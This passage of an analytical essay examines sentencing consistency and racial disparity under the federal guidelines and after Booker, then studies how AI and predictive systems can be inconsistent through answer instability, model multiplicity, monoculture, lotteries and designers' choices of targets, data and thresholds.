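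Lynch cites a Commission study which found that Black and white defendants received sentences of similar average length before the guidelines. Within ten years, the average had doubled for white defendants and quadrupled for Black defendants. The study identified the crack policy and the weight given to earlier drug convictions as major causes. These averages do not adjust for changes in the cases, and prosecutors were bringing many more drug cases to federal court. Even so, they show how a system can treat cases it defines as alike more consistently while the gap between two groups' outcomes grows.

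The Commission also exercised discretion when it left facts out. When it barred judges from departing from the guidelines because a defendant had lacked guidance as a youth, it effectively gave that fact a weight of zero in every federal courtroom. Before that, a harsh judge could ignore a defendant's childhood only in their own cases. The rule removed a difference between judges by imposing one side of a moral disagreement on everyone.

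The Sentencing Commission had no neutral way to decide whether to count uncharged conduct. If a sentence depends only on the crime of conviction, prosecutors can control it through the charges they bring. Counting everything the defendant did lets a judge raise the sentence for conduct that no prosecutor charged and no jury considered, as happened to Freddie Booker with the additional 566 grams of crack. The Commission chose to count uncharged conduct, but prosecutors kept much of their control through plea agreements.

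Baron-Evans, who worked for the federal public defenders, and Stith argue that the Commission faced too few checks for its power. Courts could not review its guidelines as they review most federal agencies' rules, and many of the guidelines came with little explanation. A trial judge who gave an unusual sentence under the guidelines, by contrast, had to state reasons and could face an appeal.

The Commission also made choices about the forms that courts use to report sentences. *The Datafication of Law* (2021) argues that seemingly technical decisions about which variables to include built past discrimination into categories that looked race-neutral, and that the resulting data continued to influence judges after *Booker*. The paper interprets how the system developed and does not estimate the effect on sentences. But Merchant's difficulties illustrate a narrower problem with the data. Because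 the form does not record the type of plea agreement, researchers who rely on it can study judges much more easily than they can study prosecutors.

### Did racial disparity grow after *Booker*?

In 2010 the Commission reported that Black men's sentences had been 5.5 percent longer than those of comparable white men before *Booker*, and that the gap had since grown to 23.3 percent. In 2012 it added two more years of cases and revised the second figure to 19.5 percent. The Commission wanted Congress to strengthen the guidelines again, and a large increase in racial disparity was a powerful argument for doing so.

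Schmitt and colleagues give the figures for four periods.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | How much longer Black men's sentences were |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 to April 2003 | Mandatory | 11.2% |
| From May 2003, after the PROTECT Act | Mandatory, with departures harder to justify | 5.5% |
| From *Booker* to *Gall*, 2005 to 2007 | Advisory | 15.2% |
| From *Gall* to September 2011 | Advisory | 19.5% |

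The gap was smallest when judges had the least freedom, as we would expect if the Commission's argument were right. But the size of the increase depends on the starting period. The gap in the last period was three and a half times the gap in the second, but not quite double the gap in the first. Many other things also changed during these years, including the mix of cases, the judges and prosecutors, and the Justice Department's policies. Comparing averages from different periods can't separate the effects of these changes from those of *Booker*.

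Starr and Rehavi tried to isolate the effect of *Booker* with a regression discontinuity design. They estimated trends in Black and white defendants' sentences before and after the decision and looked for a sudden change in the racial gap when the Court ruled. *Booker* could have caused such a change because judges almost immediately began sentencing outside the range much more often. Gradual changes, such as the appointment of new judges, should not produce a jump in a single month.

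Starr and Rehavi found no jump in the gap between Black and white men arrested for similar offenses, and it may have narrowed a little. Prosecutors brought more mandatory minimum charges against Black defendants right after the decision, but only briefly. The Commission reported a fourfold increase in the gap from 2003 to 2009, but Starr and Rehavi found no growth over that period.

Starr and Rehavi acknowledge that this design detects immediate effects, while policymakers care more about lasting ones. If disparity grew slowly as new judges replaced those who had worked under the mandatory system, the method would treat the growth as part of the background trend. *Booker* also came after months of confusion, because *Blakely* had led some courts to doubt that the guidelines were valid. *Booker* applied to every serious federal case at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

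Schmitt and colleagues objected that Starr and Rehavi had studied an unrepresentative group of cases. They calculated that the main sample covered less than 20 percent of the people convicted in the period, and said that it excluded drug and immigration cases. Starr and Rehavi (2013) replied in *On Estimating Disparity and Inferring Causation* that Schmitt and colleagues had confused two studies. Their study of charging mostly excluded drug cases, but their study of *Booker* included them and, among the major types of crime, excluded only immigration.

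They also repeated the discontinuity analysis with controls very close to the Commission's. The estimated gap fell after *Booker* in all four versions, by about 2 to 15 months. But only the largest drop was statistically significant, and the margin of error around the smallest would allow for an increase of about five months. The results don't support the claim that *Booker* suddenly made disparity worse, but they can't rule out a modest increase.

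Later research has not ended the disagreement. Yang found in 2015 that the gap between Black and white defendants had grown after *Booker*. Baron-Evans and Stith, by contrast, had argued in 2012 that judges used their new freedom to reduce disparity built into the guidelines, and that the remaining disparity came mainly from mandatory minimums. They also predicted that a study with every legally relevant fact would probably find no racial disparity in judges' decisions, but nobody has such data. The Commission continued to report large gaps. In 2018 it estimated that Black men's sentences were about 20 percent longer than those of similar white men, and Hispanic men's about 5 percent longer.

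### What controlling for the range hides

Much of this dispute is about what "similar" means. The Commission compared defendants who had similar guideline ranges, using the bottom of the range to measure how serious each case was. But the range depends partly on charges, plea agreements and findings of fact. If prosecutors treat Black and white defendants differently, two people who did the same thing may have different ranges, and the Commission would then count their cases as different.

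In the shop robbery, suppose prosecutors leave the gun out for white robbers but include it for Black robbers who did the same thing, and judges sentence everyone at the bottom of the range. White robbers get 24 months and Black robbers get 41. A study that controls for the range will find no disparity, because every sentence is at the bottom of its range.

Now suppose prosecutors start including the gun for everyone, so every range begins at 41 months, but judges go down to 24 months only for white robbers.

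| | Bottom of range, white and Black | Sentence, white and Black | Gap after controlling for the range | Gap between people who did the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 24 and 41 months | 24 and 41 months | None | 71% |
| Later | 41 and 41 months | 24 and 41 months | 71% | 71% |

Nobody's sentence has changed, but the measured disparity has risen from zero to 71 percent. Starr and Rehavi think a similar but much less extreme effect may explain the Commission's result. Between 2003 and 2009, the difference in offense levels between Black and white men arrested for similar crimes shrank. If the difference in their final sentences stayed about the same, the disparity measured against the range would appear to grow.

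The Commission's finding that judges gave Black defendants 19.5 percent longer sentences than white defendants with the same range is just as hard to interpret, because the figure would be the same whether judges were correcting an injustice or adding to one. If prosecutors had been harsher on white defendants, so that their ranges were 19.5 percent too high, judges would have been roughly correcting the error, but if prosecutors had been harsher on Black defendants, judges would have been making an existing injustice worse.

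Schmitt and colleagues defend the control by arguing that a realistic model has to include the range, since judges must calculate it and usually give it great weight. They add that the range reflects uncharged conduct and is often a better guide than an arrest code to what someone did. These are good reasons to control for the range when asking whether judges apply the guidelines evenly. In the second row of the example, judges really have begun to favor white defendants, and the Commission's method detects it. But the method can't show whether people who commit the same crime get the same sentence. The Commission recognized this limit in a 2004 report, which Starr and Rehavi quote. The Commission said that equal treatment for similar conduct would also depend on what happened before sentencing, and that when charges were unequal, there was "little a judge can do to compensate".

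The Commission also controlled for whether a judge had gone above or below the range. Its staff argued that leaving the range was a separate legal step, and that prosecutors had requested most of the sentences below it. But they also reported that white men were 25.2 percent more likely than Black men to get a sentence below the range on the judge's own initiative, and that the racial gap would have been larger without the control. If judges are more willing to go below the range for white defendants, that is one way a disparity can arise, and the control removes part of that disparity from the result.

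A study by Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach, which Starr and Rehavi discuss, avoids part of the problem by controlling for the base offense level. The shop robber's base level is 20 whether or not anyone mentions the gun, so a difference in how courts count the gun would show up as disparity. In drug cases, though, the base level depends on the quantity of drugs, which lawyers often negotiate. Fischman and Schanzenbach found substantial disparities that favored white defendants, and evidence that mandatory minimums contributed to them.

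Starr and Rehavi's own control, the arrest offense, comes earlier in the process, but people decide that too. Schmitt and colleagues note that federal agents often work with prosecutors for months before making an arrest, especially in fraud cases. If agents investigate one group more aggressively or describe its crimes in harsher terms, comparing people with the same arrest offense will hide that unfairness, just as comparing people with the same range hides unfairness in charging. The same problem arises when someone tests a risk-scoring tool by checking whether people with equal scores get equal treatment, because that test works only if the scores themselves are fair.

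## Are AI decision systems consistent?

Kahneman's remark that algorithms are "noise free" applies to only one kind of consistency, giving the same answer when given the same file twice. A system can do that and still give opposite answers to two nearly identical files, change its answers after an update, or disagree with another system that is just as accurate. Any of these can leave two similar people with different outcomes.

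### The same file twice

A scoring formula is consistent in that the same points always add up to the same total. But it treats two people alike only if their records contain the same facts. Suppose two men each miss court because they are in custody elsewhere, as one Harris County defendant did. If one clerk enters a failure to appear and another, who knows the reason, does not, the men will get different scores.

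A predictive model is a fixed calculation once its developers finish training it. Language models are less predictable. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

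An AI model often doesn't give the same answer to the same input, and one possible reason is rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions, and their order can depend on how the provider splits the work among its machines. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model builds the rest of its answer on that token and may end up arguing for the other side.

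Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest this explanation among others, although outsiders can't check it because the models are proprietary. They took 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature zero, and called a question unstable if even one answer differed from the rest. They also tried 50 of the questions on o1, a reasoning model whose temperature users could not set below 1.

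| Model | Unstable questions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| o1 (temperature 1) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

These percentages overstate how often a user would notice an inconsistency. If 19 of 20 answers favor one side, two runs picked at random will disagree 10 percent of the time. With a 14 to 6 split, they will disagree 44 percent of the time. The questions were also hard enough to divide a panel of judges, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that they required a model to account for every issue in a case rather than interpret a single phrase.

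A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the model had weighed the arguments differently. In a question about commercial speech, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't. *Noise* would call this occasion noise. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare it to a Virginia judge who lost his job for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. An agency that runs a model once gets a well-argued opinion and no sign that another run might reach the opposite result.

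All four models are now obsolete, and newer ones have done better on at least one legal task. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state's law for a car accident 100 percent of the time, which required answering consistently. But Posner and Saran designed every version of the case to have a correct answer, so their experiment was an easier test of stability than questions that split appeals judges.

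### Nearly the same file

If the shop robber takes $25,001 instead of $25,000, the 2026 sentencing guidelines raise the minimum of his sentencing range by five months. Any system that turns a score into a category has a threshold like this. When the formula is published, people can at least see the threshold and reduce its effect, as the Sentencing Commission did by making neighboring ranges overlap.

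Cen and Raghavan note that a change too small for a person to care about can flip a trained model's prediction, as if someone decided one way on the numbers 57, 23.9 and 99.1 and the opposite way on 57, 24 and 99. Researchers usually find such flips by searching for them, so the examples prove that flips are possible but not that they are common.

A language model's decision can depend on the wording of the file and the instruction as well as on the facts. In the tests described earlier, informal phrasing alone changed some verdicts. Posner and Saran review experiments by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who found that models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and often gave different answers from one another. They also cite Waldon and colleagues, who often got markedly different responses to legal questions after slight changes in wording. An applicant can't control how a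 caseworker phrases a note, and the agency may never learn that a synonym would have changed the result.

### After an update

Companies that sell access to language models often revise them without explaining what changed, whereas the Sentencing Commission publishes any change to a threshold and the date it takes effect. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that, because of these unexplained revisions, they can't guarantee that others will be able to reproduce their results.

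Replacing one model with another can change many decisions. Posner and Saran report that human judges followed the law in their car accident case only 52 percent of the time, and that some older language models did slightly worse. An agency that replaced one of those older models with GPT-5 would have reversed about half of its decisions in such cases. Every reversal would have been an improvement by the experiment's definition of a correct answer. On Peters's view of precedent, the earlier mistakes are no reason to repeat them, though they may be a reason to reopen the earlier cases.

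A model's accuracy doesn't determine how many decisions an update will change. Suppose the old model was wrong about 20 of every 100 people and the new one is wrong about 15. If the new model corrects five mistakes and repeats the other 15, only five decisions change. If it corrects all 20 and makes 15 new ones, 35 decisions change, including 15 that were previously correct.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

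Two models can also disagree when neither is better than the other. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers and knows only two things about each.

| Earned at least $40,000 | Five years in the same job | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | No | 8 | 32 |

If the lender had lent to everyone with the income and no one else, it would have been right about 78 of the 100: the 41 who had the income and repaid, and the 37 who lacked it and defaulted. It would also have been right about 78 if it had used five years in the job as the test instead, and no rule based on these two facts can do better. Suppose Dana now applies. She earns $50,000 and started her job two years ago, so she gets the loan under the income rule but not under the job rule. The lender has no reason, based on the records, to prefer either rule.

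*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) names this problem and proposes two measures of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if developers swapped their model for another of nearly equal accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. Both are 20 percent in the loan example, but they can be much higher. In one of the paper's examples, 100 people fall evenly into four groups according to two yes-or-no facts, and the outcome occurs only for people with exactly one of the two. No simple weighted formula fits that pattern. The four best formulas are each 75 percent accurate, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree about half the people, so discrepancy is 50 percent. Everyone's prediction depends on which formula the developers pick, so ambiguity is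 100 percent.

Marx and colleagues then measured the problem in eight sets of criminal justice records. One came from the news organization ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The best simple formula they could build from those records was wrong about a third of the time. Another formula, one percentage point less accurate, changed 17 percent of the predictions. For 44 percent of people, at least one formula within that margin would have changed the prediction. The test data covered only about 1,100 people, so a one-point gap could be due to chance, and a developer could reasonably treat the formulas as equally accurate. Across the eight sets, the share of people whose prediction depended on the choice of formula ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

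Ambiguity is a worst-case measure because it counts a person if any competing formula would change their prediction, even one that nobody would have built. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead tested what happens when developers repeat ordinary training with different random samples of the same data. They trained 100 models on COMPAS records. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but the models split about evenly on another.

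They summarize such splits with a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. In a larger test with random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people scored below 0.7, the score for a split of roughly 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their predictions were essentially random.

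A version of Frankel's complaint applies to these results. For the people in that last quarter, the prediction depends on which sample of old cases the developers happened to use, rather than on which judge the clerk drew. But the developers draw one sample for everyone, and the model applies the result so uniformly that nobody can tell chance was involved.

Inconsistent predictions may affect some racial groups more than others, although the evidence is mixed. When Marx and colleagues predicted violent crime, competing formulas gave conflicting predictions for 73 percent of African American defendants and 37 percent of white ones. Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency in the COMPAS data, but they used a different kind of model and measured how predictions varied under ordinary retraining rather than in the worst case.

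More accurate models would reduce disagreement, but perhaps less than one might expect. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 75 percent accurate could disagree about up to 50 percent of people, and two that are each 92 percent accurate about up to 16 percent. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that, within that limit, disagreement can rise with accuracy, because a model that fits the data more closely has a more intricate boundary between yes and no, and more people end up close to it.

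Black and colleagues also ask what a lender could tell someone like Dana, who asks why it used the model that rejected her rather than an equally accurate one that would have accepted her. They cite one possible answer from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, that nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one equally accurate model over another. This is a fair reply to someone who demands the loan, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of the refusal, since the lender could have given the same reply if it had refused everyone whom Dana's model accepted.

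### One shared mistake or many scattered ones?

According to Black and colleagues, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman think this kind of arbitrariness is a problem only when it excludes someone from opportunities across the board. A single employer with a silly hiring criterion mostly hurts itself, and the people it rejects can apply elsewhere. But if every employer buys the same software, the same people are rejected everywhere.

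Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same system, that chance is 30 percent. Human employers fall in between, because they share some prejudices. The middle row shows the case where all ten always reject a particular tenth of qualified applicants and make independent mistakes about the rest.

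| How the ten employers decide | Average wrong rejections per applicant | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 0.0006% |
| With a shared prejudice against a tenth of applicants | 3 | 10% |
| With one shared system | 3 | 30% |

The employers make the same number of mistakes in every row, so measuring average accuracy would show no difference between the rows. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call the pattern in the last row "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two employers each reject 30 percent of applicants, the expected share rejected by both is 9 percent. If the actual share is 18 percent, the measure is 2.

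Full homogenization is unlikely because it requires every employer to use the same system in the same way. But more than 700 companies used HireVue's hiring software in 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and even different software may have been trained on the same data. To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models for several tasks, such as predicting from census records whether someone has a job or health insurance. Some sets learned from the same records and others from separate random samples. Error rates were nearly identical, but models that shared records were generally more likely to fail the same individuals. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

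Studies of shared foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, found mixed effects on how much systems' failures overlap. In image tasks, models trained from scratch had more overlapping failures than models adapted from a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In text tasks, the overlap was greatest when developers left the shared model unchanged. Buying from different vendors may not guarantee independence either. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, models from three competing companies agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers but with the actual court on only 46 to 54 percent. Similar training could explain this, although the condensed questions may also have favored one side.

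A shared system can leave employers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do best by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own reviewers, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their reviewers.

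Two firms can each have reason to adopt the same algorithm even when their combined hires would be better without it. For example, say each firm will hire one of three candidates, who would be worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A human reviewer ranks them correctly 70 percent of the time and otherwise puts the best candidate last. An algorithm makes the same mistake only 10 percent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate whenever it errs, or 10 percent of the time. If each has its own reviewer, they miss her only when both reviewers err, or 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The combined value of the two hires averages 11.1 with separate reviewers and 11.0 with the shared algorithm. But a firm that kept its reviewer while its rival used the algorithm would average about 5.1, compared with 5.5 if it switched, so both firms switch.

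The loss in this example is only about 1 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models. The stronger objection to monoculture is therefore its effect on the people it shuts out.

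How much that objection matters depends on whether people get more than one try. A job applicant benefits when employers make different mistakes, but a defendant is usually sentenced once, so varying the errors only changes which defendants suffer them. If a benefit office is the only place where someone can apply, its system is a monoculture even if no other office uses it. In those settings, uniform errors have one advantage: they are easier to find and to fix for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cites research on how algorithmic decisions can make bias easier to detect and reduce. But somebody has to look for the error, and it affects everyone in the same position until they find it.

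### Leaving some decisions to chance

One way to keep the same people from always losing is to hold a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory that people who need or deserve something have a claim to it, which does not disappear because someone else's is slightly stronger. Suppose one patient has a 51 percent chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49 percent. If the hospital always picks the patient with the better odds, the second patient has no chance of getting the kidney. A lottery weighted by their claims would give them 51 and 49 percent chances of getting it.

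The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery would be very unfair when the claims differ greatly in strength. If one patient had a 99 percent chance of survival and the other a 1 percent chance, the second would still have a 1 percent chance of getting the kidney. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. If 100 people applied for 24 places, for example, the top 12 would get places outright, and the next 24 would enter a draw for the other 12.

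They tested several versions of the lottery on Swiss unemployment records, supposing that a job program had room for a quarter of the people and was meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Even without a lottery, only about 63 percent of the people with the highest predictions fit that description. In one version, they trained 11 models, gave places to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter, and raffled the rest, with better odds for people picked by more models. With random forests, this meant raffling 32 percent of the places, and the share of correct choices fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent, because the models could barely distinguish between the people in the raffle.

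A lottery can also reduce the effect of small score differences near a cutoff. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes one in which a candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with their score, from zero to 100 percent. Suppose the chance is zero at 60 points and 100 percent at 80. Raising a score from 70 to 71 then increases the chance from 50 to 55 percent. With a fixed cutoff at 71, the same point would increase it from zero to 100 percent.

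Some people will think this gets fairness wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* raises the possibility that when claims are unequal, fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. It adds that even someone who accepts Broome's theory can defend something close to monoculture. For instance, employers could share one set of scores and each hold a separate lottery weighted by those scores.

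Lotteries also seem to bring back the luck that sentencing reformers wanted to remove. Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, which people make without thinking or without realizing they are choosing, from random ones, which they deliberately leave to chance. Jain and colleagues add that human inconsistency is a poor substitute for a lottery, because it doesn't follow the strength of people's claims and often concentrates bad outcomes on marginalized groups. Both replies are reasonable, but people may still find it harder to challenge a lost draw than a decision based on a reason they could show to be mistaken.

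Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal to use lotteries. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, and each is entitled to a decision on the facts of their own case, so drawing lots would be unfair. This matches Feinberg's idea of noncomparative justice, and it rules out lotteries for the defendants in the COMPAS data whose predictions were coin tosses. Cooper and colleagues suggest combining many models and making no prediction when they disagree too much, which would leave those cases for someone else to decide. Marx and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving people the favorable prediction when competing models conflict. At a bail hearing, that would probably mean release, and some of those released would miss court or commit crimes. This policy could apply to as many as 44 percent of defendants in the COMPAS records, depending on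 how large a difference in accuracy developers treat as a tie.

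## What do designers decide before an AI system sees a case?

Designers decide what the system predicts, which records it learns from, which facts it counts and how much risk is too much. They also decide when two models are accurate enough to be treated as tied. A developer who treats a difference of one percentage point as a tie influences which defendants are released, perhaps years before any of them is arrested.

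The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the resulting shift of power in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the people whose cases they decide and have wide discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but mostly by filling in fields that a program processes. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer the public's questions. The paper's examples are Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

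Bovens and Zouridis concluded that much of the caseworkers' discretion had passed to the people who turn legislation into software. Suppose a law gives larger grants to students who live away from home. The programmer has to decide whether to rely on a student's registered address, and how to treat a student who spends half the week with her parents. A caseworker might have decided this differently for two students, but the programmer's choice applies to all of them, and the programmer may not think of it as a legal decision.

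### What the system predicts

Nobody has a record of every crime people commit after release, so developers of recidivism tools, which estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, have to predict something they can count. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, examined how they choose this measure. Most tools count arrests, including those that end in dropped charges or acquittal. The researchers who built Ohio's tools had also collected data on convictions and probation violations, but they chose arrests largely because waiting for later stages of each case would have made the study longer.

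Developers also choose the period a prediction covers. Ohio's tools predict arrest within one year, COMPAS covers about two years, and a Canadian tool for violent crime covers five. If 10 percent of the people in a group who have not yet been rearrested are arrested in each year after release, then 10 percent of the group are recidivists under a one-year definition and 41 percent under a five-year definition.

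Counting arrests affects fairness because an arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested. If officers patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, people in the two neighborhoods who commit the same offenses may have different records, and a tool trained on those records will score their neighbors differently too. Eaglin argues that choices like this one lead tools to rate Black men as riskier than other defendants.

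Predicting recidivism also favors one purpose of punishment over others. A judge may care about retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as protecting the public, but a risk score addresses only public protection. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia’s Scales*, uses the term "philosophy anchoring" for the danger that a precise-looking number will pull the judge toward that one purpose.

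The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from health care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Its designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient target. Obermeyer told Scientific American that it is an efficient summary of health needs and that many data sets already include it in a usable form.

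But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were considerably healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fixing this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The program was consistent in that it gave patients with the same predicted cost the same score. Even if it had predicted cost perfectly, it could still have passed over the sicker patient, because the designers' error was to use cost as a measure of need.

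South Korean courts now face a similar choice. In December 2025 the country's Supreme Court adopted a roadmap for using AI in stages, with tasks that include improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on programs that predict court judgments. They argue that researchers should distinguish between predicting whether the defendant is guilty, which legal provision applies, and what the sentence should be. They also argue that defining the task is itself a decision with legal consequences.

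Suppose developers train a program on past convictions to predict a sentence from the facts in an indictment. Because every defendant in its training data was found guilty, the program will produce a sentence for anyone, including someone whose guilt is in doubt. A lawyer would probably notice this problem sooner than an engineer, but Choi and Oh found no Korean study on the subject that an engineer and a jurist had written together.

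### Which records and which facts

A model can learn only from the cases its developers give it. Eaglin reports that one of Ohio's tools is based on 681 adults whom courts referred to probation services over about six months. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission used records on more than 41,000 people, but the records came from only four of the state's 67 counties. A defendant in the other 63 counties gets a score based on how people elsewhere behaved and how the police there responded.

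Developers then have to clean the records. Eaglin imagines a file in which a 27-year-old has just finished a 100-year sentence for armed robbery. This is obviously a mistake, but one researcher might change the sentence to ten years, another to one year, and a third might delete the file. A single correction will rarely matter much, but outsiders usually can't tell how many corrections developers made.

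Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did serious harm by using the data the government had instead of the data the law required. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had yearly totals, so the government's program often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported while on benefits, the program treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment, and the person had to prove otherwise.

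Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the program will calculate that she was overpaid $200 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes $2,600, when she actually owes nothing. Someone who earned the same total from steady work would not have faced a false debt, so the method was hardest on people with irregular work.

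In 2019 the government accepted in court that a debt calculated this way was not valid, and the next year it agreed to repay about A$720 million. A royal commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The designers had removed the step in which a caseworker would have looked at the woman's payslips and seen the problem in minutes.

Designers must choose which facts to count, the question that divided the Sentencing Commission and its critics. According to Eaglin, developers often include gender in recidivism tools but generally leave out race for constitutional and ethical reasons, even though it correlates with recidivism. The Canadian tool counts whether a person lived with their biological parents until age 16. Under the mandatory guidelines, federal judges could consider almost none of the facts that predict violence except a criminal record. A risk tool can bring such facts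 back into sentencing without a legislature voting for it, and Eaglin found no sign that developers had consulted states' rules about which facts may affect a sentence.

Starr (2013) argues in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* that using demographic and socioeconomic facts to predict risk at sentencing violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and is bad policy. Developers can reply that leaving out a predictive fact makes the tool less accurate, which also hurts people, but this applies only to facts that improve predictions. Karp (2023) found that answers to questions about a person's attitudes and associates correlate only weakly with recidivism, and that including them has made tools less accurate.

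Developers must also decide how much each fact counts. Some give every factor one point, and others give more points to stronger predictors. Eaglin reports that developers now regard the two methods as equally accurate, but the methods can rank people differently. Suppose one man is young, single and unemployed, and another has a previous conviction but none of those three traits. With one point per factor, the first man scores 3 and the second scores 1. If a conviction is worth four points instead, the second man scores 4 and is rated the higher risk. Some tools also count one event twice. Pennsylvania's model counted arrests and convictions separately, even when both came from the same offense.

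### Where to draw the line

Someone must set a threshold to turn predictions into decisions. Suppose a court has 400 defendants, 100 each at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent risk of reoffending if released. Assume the predictions are exactly right, so that 10 people in the lowest group would reoffend, 20 in the next, and so on. The table shows what happens when the court detains everyone above a given risk level.

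| Detain everyone above | People detained | Detained who would not have reoffended | Offenses by people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 210 | 10 |
| 25% | 200 | 130 | 30 |
| 35% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Each policy is consistent because everyone with the same risk gets the same decision. But the 200 people in the middle two groups are all detained under the first policy and all released under the last, so their freedom depends on whoever chose the threshold rather than on which judge they get.

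A designer can't determine which policy to choose just by making predictions more accurate, because the policies differ in how they trade one kind of error for another. Lowering the threshold from 35 to 15 percent prevents 50 offenses but also detains 150 more people who would have done nothing wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an offense is compared with a needless detention.

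This comparison determines the threshold. Say that one offense is *k* times as bad as one needless detention, and that a defendant's risk is *p*. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of *kp*, because an offense happens with probability *p*. Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the probability that the detention was needless. Detention has the lower cost when *kp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

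*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If an offense is three times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold should be 25 percent. A designer who picks 15 percent is treating an offense as nearly six times as bad, and one who picks 35 percent is treating it as not quite twice as bad. They may not realize they are making this comparison. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we applied his ratio to detention, *k* would be one tenth and the threshold 91 percent, so the court would release all 400 defendants.

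The usual measure of a tool's accuracy does not help designers make this choice. Researchers compare pairs of people, one who reoffended and one who didn't, and count how often the tool gave the person who reoffended the higher score. Random scoring would get 50 percent, and Eaglin reports that most tools get between 60 and 80. In the example the figure is 67 percent at any threshold, counting ties as half, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for all three policies.

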